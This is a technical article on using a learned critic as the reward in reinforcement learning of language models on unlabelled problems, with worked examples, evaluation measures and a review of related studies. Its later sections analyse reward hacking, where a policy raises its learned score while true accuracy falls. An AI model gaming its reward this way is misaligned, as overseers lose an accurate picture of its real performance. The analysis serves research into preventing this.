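# Using a learned critic as the reward for unlabelled problems

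## Labelled problems, unlabelled problems and the role of a critic

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The method is simplest in mathematics and programming, where responses are easy to score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a computer can compare a final answer with a known one, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0.

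A labelled problem comes with a way to check answers during training, and an unlabelled problem does not. Much of what people want from language models is unlabelled, including written proofs, research and advice.

Some training algorithms train a critic, also known as a value model, alongside the language model to predict the final reward of a response. If the critic predicts well on labelled problems, its prediction can serve as the reward on unlabelled ones. But critics make mistakes, and training reinforces a response that the critic overrates just as strongly as one that deserves the same score. Because reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores, a small error rate at the start of training can become a large one by the end.

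### Eight attempts at one sum

Suppose a language model is being trained on the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose reference answer is 408. The policy is this model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. The trainer samples eight responses, called rollouts, from the policy. Two end in 408 and six end in some other number. A verifier is anything that judges whether a response is correct. Here it can be one line of code that gives the two correct responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

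Before the update, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward. The simplest baseline is the group's average, which here is 2/8 = 0.25. The result, called the advantage, is +0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes a response's tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all eight responses had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

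This is almost all of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.433 in the example, so the final advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, rather than the eight in the example.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, predates GRPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its main feature is a limit on how far one update can go, which GRPO inherits. The algorithm compares the new probability of each action with the old one. Once that ratio has moved outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average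 normalised score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with no restraint on the update. The negative average was due to one task on which training went badly wrong.

PPO gets its baseline from a critic. After every token, the critic predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. If it predicts 0.6 halfway through an attempt at 17 × 24, and the attempt ends in 408, the advantage at that point is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 (in the simplest setting, where later rewards count in full). If the attempt fails, the advantage is −0.6. The baseline reflects how each attempt is going, whereas GRPO uses one number for the whole group. But PPO needs a second model for the critic, typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* gives this burden as a reason for dropping the critic. Many developers then dropped it too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlocking the Critic* that recent reasoning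 systems train no critic, and that teams who do train one discard it afterwards. Their method, reward-free policy optimisation, keeps the critic and uses it as the reward.

### A critic among other sources of reward

Several kinds of model and program can score a response, and papers use their names inconsistently. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classifies the learned ones by what they predict and what they learn from. The table adds the rule-based verifier to his classification.

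| Source of the score | What it learns from | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | Nothing; a programmer writes it | The response passes the check or fails it |
| Preference reward model | Pairs of responses, with the better one marked | How strongly a judge would favour this response over another |
| Process reward model | Labels on single steps of reasoning | Whether this step is sound |
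| Outcome reward model | Finished responses marked correct or incorrect | Chance that the response is correct |
| Critic | Final rewards of the policy's own rollouts | Expected final reward, given the text so far |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual design for preference scores, only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. A single score therefore doesn't give the probability that a response is correct.

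A process reward model judges whether the steps so far are sound, while a critic estimates the chance of eventual success. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) stress in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that the two can differ. A student who has made no error but has picked a hopeless method should score high on soundness and low on chance of success. Step labels are expensive because someone has to read each line, so some projects instead sample many continuations from each step and record how often they reach the right answer. This in effect trains the process reward model to do a critic's job.

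The critic most closely resembles an outcome reward model. Lambert distinguishes them by noting that an outcome reward model trains on a fixed set of labels, while a critic trains alongside the policy, on fresh rollouts, and supplies a baseline. But when the only reward is a single 1 or 0 at the end, both approximate the same quantity. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) shows that the expected reward of an unfinished solution equals the probability that its final answer will be correct. A frozen critic used as the reward therefore differs little from an outcome reward model. Few experiments have used critics as rewards, but a great many have used learned reward models, and evidence about how those fail ought to apply to critics too.

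### Where the labels run out

The most obvious obstacle to labelling problems is the labour required. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DE-Venus* that reference answers take a lot of work to construct, and that specialised fields need experts who are scarce. For example, a question about a rare drug interaction needs a pharmacologist, and training may call for tens of thousands of questions.

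Proofs are hard to label because there is no final answer to match. The response is the argument itself, and one false line invalidates it. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, can supply the label, but only for proofs written in its own formal language. Open-ended work is even harder to label. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot cleaning an office. The reward should reflect how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but no user has that much time for every training example.

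A learned critic is one of several substitutes for the missing labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists methods that reward the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers or for being confident in what it wrote. Li and colleagues add self-grading and machine-written rubrics. The critic's advantage over these is that it was trained on true labels, even if they belonged to other problems.

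Without the label 408, the trainer has to score the same eight responses with the critic. Sampling, the baseline calculation and the update stay the same. Suppose the critic gives the two correct responses 0.9 and 0.6, and the six wrong ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The trainer counts anything above 0.55 as correct, so three responses earn a reward of 1 and the baseline rises to 3/8. The wrong response that scored 0.7 receives an advantage of +0.625, the same as the two correct ones, so the update can't distinguish it from them. An incorrect response that the learned reward scores as correct is called an accepted error.

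### The idea before language models

Amodei and colleagues treated rarely seen rewards as a safety problem, which they called scalable oversight. If the true judgement is impractical to make often, designers fall back on signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt on the floor, and an agent that optimises for less visible dirt has reason to sweep the mess under the rug. They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework, drawing on an informal essay by one of them. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. They were most interested in the version where the agent chooses which episodes to ask about.

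Their first suggestion was to train a model to predict the reward and apply it to the unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for its lower reliability. They said this looked feasible because many algorithms already fit a strong baseline, which is very like a reward predictor. This was an early form of the critic-as-reward proposal, which Li and colleagues tried on a language model ten years later.

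Later the same year, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) gave a formal definition of the problem and an algorithm for it. In this definition, a distribution of environments shares one reward function. The agent can gather experience in two sets of environments drawn from that distribution, but can evaluate the reward in only one of them. The aim is a policy that does well across the whole distribution. The paper's example is a car that learns on closed courses, where instruments record how it did, and must then drive on public roads.

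On simulated control tasks, Finn and colleagues compared ways of using the unlabelled set. Fitting a reward predictor to the labelled environments and training on its predictions often worked better than using the original policy unchanged. They warned, though, that a predictor fitted in one set of environments may be inaccurate in another where the agent meets different situations. Their own algorithm, which did better than the fixed predictor, treated successful behaviour from the labelled environments as a demonstration and alternated between revising the inferred reward and improving the policy.

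The definition assumes that both sets of environments come from the same distribution. This assumption fits language models poorly, since problems often lack labels because they are harder or more specialised than the labelled ones, or because they ask for a proof instead of a number. A critic trained on competition mathematics with numerical answers is not guaranteed to work on these problems.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*. They worked with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object in a box, insert one, slide one, and stack a banana. For each task they had a log of about 8,000 recorded episodes and set half aside for learning a reward. In one set of experiments, the only supervision was a set of 181 to 371 episodes, depending on the task, that were known to be successful.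 They used the learned reward to label the log, then trained a policy on the labelled data. On several tasks their best method came close to training with the true reward, while plain imitation of the successful episodes reached only a third to two thirds of that level. They concluded that policy training was quite robust to flaws in the reward model.

That conclusion is not a reliable guide here because the learning was offline. The policy trained on a fixed log and never produced new behaviour for the reward model to score. The algorithm was also a weighted form of imitation, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the log. A language model trained with PPO or GRPO writes new responses at every step, and the learned reward scores each of them, so the policy has many more chances to encounter any flaws in the reward model.

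Language-model researchers have since trained models with partial labels. *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels, using agreement among the policy's answers on the unlabelled problems. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) is closer to using a critic. It trains a correctness classifier on a small labelled set, applies it to reasoning on unlabelled problems, and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that the classifier accepts most confidently. The model therefore learns to imitate the selected reasoning and does not search for outputs that the classifier scores highly.

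### AUC, calibration and KL divergence

Two of these measures describe how good a critic is, and KL divergence describes how far training has moved the policy.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The eight responses to 17 × 24 make 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The critic scores the correct response higher in 11 of them. In the other pair, the incorrect response scores 0.7 and the correct one 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Even with an AUC this high, one in three of the responses that training reinforced was wrong.

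Because those responses all answer one problem, 0.92 is a within-problem AUC. Pooling responses to many problems gives an overall AUC, which can make a critic look much better than it is. For example, a policy might get an easy problem right nine times in ten and a hard one right once in ten. A critic that only recognises difficulty would score every response to the easy problem 0.9 and every response to the hard one 0.1. Its overall AUC would be 0.90, but its within-problem AUC would be 0.5. It would be useless as a reward under GRPO, because all the responses to a problem would get the same score and every advantage would be zero. In practice, the critic that Li and colleagues studied rose over training to an overall AUC of 0.965 but a within-problem AUC of 0.842.

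A critic is well calibrated if its scores match how often responses are correct. If it scores 100 responses at 0.8 and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.2. The critic that scores responses only by problem difficulty is perfectly calibrated, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a critic can tell correct from incorrect responses to the same problem. A critic can also rank responses well but be poorly calibrated. For example, halving a calibrated critic's scores ruins the calibration without changing the ranking or the AUC. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem across nine saved versions of their critic, where the best cut-off between correct and incorrect responses ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

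Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the average, over all possible responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, weighted by the new probabilities. If the starting policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and the trained policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. The divergence is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and ln 1000, about 6.9, if the policy now always gives a response it used to give once in a thousand attempts. Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of roughly 0.02 after a single PPO update on a simulated hopping robot.

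The divergence measure is also used to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where increases in the learned reward stop improving the true reward, meaning actual correctness. *DeepSeekMath* describes subtracting a divergence penalty from the reward at every token as standard practice when PPO trains against a reward model.

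## Turning a trained critic into a reward

Reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), the method of Li and colleagues, starts with ordinary supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on 45,000 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained it with PPO for 800 steps on DAPO-Math-17k, roughly 17,000 competition problems with reference answers, using a rule-based verifier to check each final answer. The critic began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of the next token. Each step used eight rollouts per problem, on 64 problems for the first 500 steps and 128 for the remaining 300, for a total of 563,200 labelled rollouts.

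Li and colleagues saved the policy at step 700 and the critic at step 800. They froze the critic, so that its weights no longer changed, and went on training the policy without the verifier. One step of this label-free stage works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 128 problems.
2. The critic reads each response and produces a number after every token.
3. The number after the last token, corrected for length and compared with a cut-off, becomes a reward of 1 or 0.
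4. The numbers after earlier tokens serve as baselines, as in ordinary PPO.
5. PPO updates the policy and leaves the critic alone.

The length correction and the cut-off come from 512 labelled rollouts, and after that the method needs no more labels. It applies no KL penalty. PPO already computes the critic's values, so the reward requires no extra computation, and skipping the critic's own updates cuts the time per step by 28%. The supervised run that produced the critic took 901 GPU-hours of training, compared with 281 for 300 steps of RFPO.

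### Why the score approximates a probability

After each token, the critic predicts a value V, and PPO trains it to reduce the squared error (V − R)², where R is the reward that the full response earned. The target is R at every token because Li and colleagues set both the discount γ and the parameter λ to 1. A lower γ would shrink rewards that arrive later, and a lower λ would make the target rely more on the critic's own later predictions and less on the actual outcome.

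Write y≤t for the first t tokens of a response y to a problem x. Suppose that the policy, continuing from y≤t, reaches a correct answer with probability p. Then R is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the average squared error of predicting V is

p(1 − V)² + (1 − p)V² = (V − p)² + p(1 − p).

The p(1 − p) part is noise in the outcomes, and no prediction can reduce it. The rest vanishes when V = p. If p is 0.6, for instance, predicting 0.6 gives an average error of 0.24 and predicting 0.9 gives 0.33. A perfectly trained critic would therefore satisfy

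V(x, y≤t) = Pr(correct | x, y≤t).

This interpretation would not hold if rewards were discounted. With γ = 0.999 and 3,000 tokens left, the target would be about 0.05 even for a response certain to succeed.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this probability should change as the response grows. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the policy's probability of writing that token in attempts that end correctly, divided by its probability of writing it in attempts that end wrongly. If an attempt has an even chance of success and the next token is nine times as likely in failing attempts, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9 and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

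The critic's target for a complete response doesn't depend on the policy. For example, any response to "What is 17 × 24?" that ends in 408 is correct, so its target is always 1. The target for an unfinished response changes as the policy changes. A weak policy that has written "17 × 24 = 340 +" might go on to the right answer 60% of the time, and the same policy after more training might do so 90% of the time. A critic frozen at the earlier stage would still give about 0.6, which was accurate when its training stopped but is now too low.

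The value of an unfinished response depends on which model will finish it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate an eight-billion-parameter model's chance of success from its partial solutions. The mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. A far smaller critic trained on that model's own results reached 0.051. GPT-5 could presumably follow the mathematics, but it could not judge well how reliable the other model was.

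In RFPO, staleness mainly affects the baseline, since the reward comes from the end of the response. Errors are safer in the baseline than in the reward. Shan and colleagues point out that a baseline leaves the expected objective unchanged, so a critic in its usual role as a baseline is resistant to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. A critic that supplies the reward loses this protection, because its errors become part of what the policy optimises.

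A response that hits the token limit is a borderline case. In RFPO's main runs, between 26.5% and 28.5% of training rollouts reached the limit of 5,120 tokens, and the critic scored them where they stopped. A verifier would also judge them as they stood, so the correct label can change only if the limit does. Li and colleagues also tested a limit of 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of rollouts finished, and of the rollouts that the critic scored above the cut-off, 21% were correct. When they took long rollouts and showed the critic only the first 1,024 tokens, 88% of those scored above the cut-off were correct. The critic had learned to forecast the outcome of responses with thousands of tokens left, and under the shorter limit it presumably kept scoring as if responses still had that many left.

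### How well the frozen critic ranked responses

Li and colleagues tracked the critic during training by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of its errors divided by the variance of the true outcomes. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a constant guess scores 0. The untrained critic scored −32, so the variance of its errors was 33 times that of the outcomes. By step 800 its score had risen to about 0.55.

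A separate test measured how well the critic ranks responses. Ten saved versions of the policy each answered the same 512 problems 32 times, and nine saved versions of the critic scored all the responses. From the earliest critic to the latest, overall AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 and within-problem AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842. The frozen critic was the second latest, at 0.960 and 0.837. For comparison, a rule that always prefers the shorter response had a within-problem AUC of 0.583. Across the nine versions, explained variance had a correlation of 0.91 with within-problem AUC, so it may be an easy way to monitor a critic during training, though all nine came from a single run.

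The 0.837 slightly overstates the critic's ability, because responses that ran out of tokens were correct only 8% to 14% of the time, which makes some comparisons between finished and unfinished attempts easy. Among finished attempts alone, the frozen critic's within-problem AUC was 0.746, meaning it scored the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of the pairs. Across the ten policies, one in eight of the responses above RFPO's cut-off (before the length correction) was incorrect.

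The critic's ability to rank attempts also emerges late in the response. Li and colleagues took 1,024 rollouts on 128 problems, showed the frozen critic only the beginning of each rollout, and compared its score with the outcome. Within-problem AUC is calculated from the 46 problems on which the policy both succeeded and failed.

| Tokens visible | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Share of score variance that lies between problems |
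|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% |

After 256 tokens, the critic's overall AUC is close to its maximum, but it ranks attempts at the same problem little better than chance. It separates hard problems from easy ones but gives nearly the same score to every attempt at a given problem. Using these early scores to stop bad attempts and save computation would therefore mean stopping attempts more or less at random. By 4,096 tokens the critic can rank attempts reasonably well, but 62% of them have finished by then.

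Finding the step at which an attempt goes wrong is harder still. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance of success at several points in each response by sampling many continuations, then checked whether a PPO critic's score moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. The directions matched 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. When the policy falsely claimed in one response that an equation had only one solution, the chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's score rose by 0.04. Their critic came from a different run than Li and colleagues' and may have been worse, but both results suggest that a critic's score for a whole response is more reliable than the changes in its score along the way.

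### Withheld labels

The "unlabelled" problems in the RFPO experiments had reference answers, but the label-free runs did not use them. The only problem set Li and colleagues name for reinforcement learning is DAPO-Math-17k. They used it to train the critic, and the label-free runs used the same problems in the same order as the supervised run they were compared with.

The critic had also seen these problems many times. Its 800 training steps drew 70,400 problems from a set of about 17,000, which is roughly four passes, or 33 labelled attempts per problem if the draws were even. A critic with four billion parameters could have learned that responses to this question tend to be right when they end in 408. Its reward on this question would then depend partly on a memorized answer, which would not help on a new question. The high AUC after 256 tokens may also come partly from memorization, since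 the critic's training labels reflected how often the policy succeeded on each problem.

One result seems to count against memorisation. The critic ranked attempts that were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens with a within-problem AUC of 0.84, so it didn't need to see a final answer. But an unfinished attempt may already have stated a candidate answer, and only 30 problems had enough unfinished attempts to compare.

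Li and colleagues test the policy on new problems from competitions and a science benchmark, where it roughly matches a policy trained with labels throughout. This suggests that the policy learned something general, but they don't measure how accurately the critic scores attempts at those problems. The study therefore supports only the claim that a frozen critic can replace the verifier on the problems the critic was trained on. Testing whether the critic transfers to new problems would require splitting the problems in two, training the critic with labels from one part only, and then using it to train the policy on the other.

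### Critics and judges on new problems

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, come closest to that test. They trained Galactica-125M, a very small language model, on grade-school word problems. One of their rewards came from a reranker, a model trained on solutions to the labelled GSM8K problems to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. This is an outcome reward model, so it should behave much like a frozen critic. They applied it to about 385,000 questions written by GPT-4, without using any answers. The small model's score on GSM8K's test questions rose from 21.83% to 32.98%. From the same starting point, reinforcement learning with true labels on GSM8K's 7,356 training questions reached 30.48%.

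So a learned judge can be useful on questions it has never seen. But the comparison favoured the judge, because the unlabelled set was 52 times as large as the labelled one and the reranker had over 50 times as many parameters as the model it was used to train. The new questions were also close imitations of the old ones.

Accuracy fell when the questions changed more. Shen and colleagues took 200 questions each from GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for each question. The reranker scored the correct solution higher 87.5% of the time on GSM8K and 80.5% on SVAMP, so its error rate rose by more than half. These percentages estimate within-problem AUC. SVAMP solutions are not harder to judge in general, since Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model prompted to answer yes or no, went from 88% on GSM8K to 93% on SVAMP.

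Transfer also depends on the policy. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with SVAMP as the target, using the same reranker and unlabelled questions. Training with the reranker alone collapsed for both small models they tried. In this kind of collapse, the learned reward stays high while accuracy falls sharply. Mixing in true labels prevented the collapse.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also reports that process reward models trained on school and easier competition mathematics lose accuracy on problems at the level of the AIME, a difficult American competition. One trained on mathematics generalized to physics and chemistry but performed significantly worse in psychology and history. The survey counts a change in the model that writes the responses as a separate kind of distribution shift, since models differ in the length and structure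 of their reasoning.

Shan and colleagues measured critics' errors directly on new problem sets. They trained two critics for the same fixed policy, a standard one and one that writes out some reasoning before it gives a score. The figures are mean squared errors against success rates they estimated from repeated continuations.

| Problem set | Relation to the training problems | Standard critic | Critic that reasons first |
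|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Same source | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500 | Easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA | General science | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The standard critic's error doubled on easier mathematics but was lowest on the AIME. A base model fails most AIME problems nearly every time, so a critic can get a low error there by predicting failure, even if it is no better at judging hard problems. Such a critic would be useless as a reward. Within-problem AUC on the new sets would have been more informative.

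Verifiers that choose among finished responses after training provide another kind of evidence. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) developed RL^V, which uses each labelled rollout both to train the policy in the usual way and to teach the same model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. At test time, the model writes many solutions to a problem, scores each by the probability it gives to "Yes", and picks the answer with the highest total score.

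Training RL^V on labelled mathematics produced a verifier that was useful beyond the problems it was trained on, which all came from MATH, a set of competition problems. It was compared with a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no training as a verifier, and that was prompted to judge its own solutions. With 512 solutions per question, RL^V was more than 10% more accurate than this model on graduate-level physics questions. It also did better on harder mathematics problems that each combine two skills from MATH.

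Sareen and colleagues also tried a PPO critic as a verifier. It worked, but less well than RL^V, and averaging its values over the whole solution worked better than using the value after the last token. This may matter for RFPO, which takes its reward from the last token, although the two critics were trained differently and Li and colleagues trained theirs for much longer.

Choosing among finished responses tests a verifier much less severely than training on its scores. The policy stays fixed during selection, so the verifier only has to score the errors that the policy already makes. In a weighted vote, a single overrated solution can also be outvoted.

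Some recent methods, such as *TraPO*, train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems, but their reward on the unlabelled ones comes from the policy's own answers. *GeoMin* (2026) is closer to using a critic. It models how the internal features of correct and incorrect rollouts differ on the labelled problems, then uses that model to decide which self-generated rewards to trust on the unlabelled ones. It outperformed full supervision with 10% of the labels. It transfers a judgement about the reward's reliability to new problems, which may be easier than transferring a judgement about correctness. None of these studies freezes a PPO critic and uses it as the only reward on problems the critic never saw.

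### Training more accurate critics

Several teams worked on better critics in 2026. They kept the true reward and used the critic only as a baseline, so training did not push their policies toward responses that the critic overrated. Their results are still relevant to which critics would be worth using as rewards.

Leaving rollouts that hit the token limit out of the critic's training data can change what it predicts. Some developers do this because the rewards for those rollouts are noisy. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show in *EasyPPO* that the critic then estimates the chance of success given that the response finishes. If half of all attempts run out of tokens and fail, and 60% of the rest are correct, the critic's value at the start will be 0.6 when the true chance is 0.3. In their coding experiment, leaving these rollouts out of both the policy's and the critic's updates led to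 a policy that almost never finished, even as its average reward on finished responses improved. They recommend keeping unfinished rollouts in the critic's training data and leaving them out only when updating the policy.

Zhou and colleagues also found that problems whose rewards vary widely dominate the critic's updates. They weight each problem in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards, which balances the updates without changing the value the critic should converge to. With these changes and smaller critic batches, training remained stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks, where ordinary PPO often collapsed late in training.

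A different loss function can improve calibration. *Start Classifying* (2026) finds that critics trained with squared error, which in theory leads to the right probability, are overconfident about attempts that will probably fail. It instead divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the critic to spread probability over the bins near the observed outcome. The average over the bins is the critic's value. On partial solutions to AIME problems, this reduced calibration error by 18%. The largest improvement was on attempts with less than an even chance of success, where the Brier score (a mean squared error for probabilities) fell from 0.296 to 0.121. These attempts matter most when the critic is used as a reward, because wrong answers are accepted when the critic overrates likely failures.

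Wang and colleagues built the Bayesian update into the critic. Their critic outputs a change in the log-odds of success at each token and adds up the changes, instead of predicting each value afresh. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. This improvement is very small, but policies trained with the new critic scored 7 to 8 points higher on mathematics, so better tracking of individual steps may not fully explain the higher scores.

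Shan and colleagues trained standard critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found that larger critics were not clearly more accurate. The average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. They argue that estimating a value can take more sequential computation than a single pass through a network allows, so their own critic reasons in writing first. Its errors were smaller, and they shrank as the model grew. When asked to pick the most promising of eight possible next passages, the standard critic chose correctly 20% of the time and the reasoning critic 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Training with the reasoning critic takes about 2.1 times as much computation per step as ordinary PPO.

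## Why optimising against a critic magnifies its errors

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation pushes a policy toward kinds of response that were rare in the critic's training data, where the critic's scores are least reliable. The policy therefore encounters the critic's mistakes more often than it would by chance.

### Picking the highest score

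Suppose a policy writes n equally good responses to a problem. The critic's score for each one is its true value plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the scores are right on average. But the response with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and the expected size of that error is 0.56σ for n = 2, 1.42σ for n = 8, 2.51σ for n = 100 and 3.24σ for n = 1,000. If σ is 0.1, the critic overrates the top-scoring response out of 100 by about 0.25 on average.

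Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They study best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses without changing the policy. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the critic's errors are normally distributed, its expected overestimate of the selected response grows without limit as n grows.

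Overrating does no harm here, because the responses are equally good. When they differ in quality, the score reflects both the real differences and the critic's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works out the case where quality and error are independent and both normal. Expected quality rises with the score, at a rate equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the score. If quality and error vary equally, each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point. The errors therefore make selection less efficient, but selecting harder never lowers expected quality. In the paper's experiments, true reward did eventually fall, so the errors there must have had some other form.

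A critic's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extreme score then usually reflects an extreme error and is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while its true reward is no better than at the start, even if it stays very close to its starting point in KL divergence. However, the two preference reward models examined in the paper appeared to have light tails, and the paper notes that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A critic trained to predict rewards of 0 and 1 is unlikely to produce enormous scores, so heavy tails are probably not its main weakness.

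A more likely weakness is that the critic's errors depend on how good the response is. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors are normally distributed and vary most on bad responses, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger and larger pool can end up worse than picking at random. For example, suppose correct responses score 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and incorrect ones score 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are equally common, a correct response outscores an incorrect one 97% of the time. But among responses that score above 1, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 43 to 1. The highest-scoring response would therefore usually be correct in a small pool but incorrect in a large enough one.

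### How training shifts probability

A simple model of training gives each response y a probability that depends on its starting probability π0(y), its score s(y) and the strength of optimisation η:

π_η(y) = π0(y) · exp(η · s(y)) / Z(η),

where Z(η) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At η = 0 this is the starting policy, and as η increases, high scores count for more. Khalaf and colleagues note that this is the exact policy that maximises the average score minus a KL penalty of weight 1/η. RFPO has no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective fixes η, and it is natural to think of η as rising while training continues. Actual PPO or GRPO training follows this path only roughly.

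Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to η gives

d ln π_η(y) / dη = s(y) − E_η[s],

where E_η is the average under the current policy. A response gains probability when its score is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by the response's probability and its true reward r(y), then adding up over all responses, gives the rate at which the average true reward changes:

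dE_η[r] / dη = E_η[r · (s − E_η[s])] = Cov_η(r, s).

The true reward therefore rises while its covariance with the score is positive, and falls once the covariance turns negative. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same turning point for a softened version of best-of-n. Replacing r with s in the formula gives the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the average score can't fall even when the true reward does.

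When the true reward is 1 or 0, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the average score of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, where p is the policy's accuracy. Training improves accuracy as long as this difference in average scores is positive. But training also changes which incorrect responses the policy writes, which can change the difference.

Suppose a problem has three possible responses. The policy starts with a 50% chance of giving the correct one, which the critic scores at 0.9, and a 49% chance of giving a plainly wrong one, which the critic scores at 0.1. It has a 1% chance of giving the third, which is also wrong but which the critic scores at 1.0.

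| η | Correct | Plainly wrong | Overrated error | Average score | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.509 | 0 |
| 7 | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 0.901 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 0.913 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 0.952 | 2.04 |
| 60 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 0.989 | 3.83 |

At the start, incorrect responses score 0.12 on average, while the correct response scores 0.9. By η = 7 the plainly wrong response has almost disappeared, and the remaining incorrect responses score 0.93 on average. Accuracy peaks just before this, at just under 96%, when the covariance turns negative at η ≈ 6.6. After that, correct responses become less likely and overrated incorrect ones more likely. By η = 40 the policy is less accurate than before training, even though its average score has risen steadily.

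*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a substitute reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the substitute leaves the true reward lower than that policy's. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, the two rewards were positively correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after optimisation.

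The true reward does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues list three other patterns, in which it rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then recovers. Gui and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n, the true reward can decline only if higher-scoring responses are worse on average somewhere on the critic's scale. In the example, this happens between scores of 0.9 and 1.0. Without the overrated response, more optimisation would have brought accuracy ever closer to 100%.

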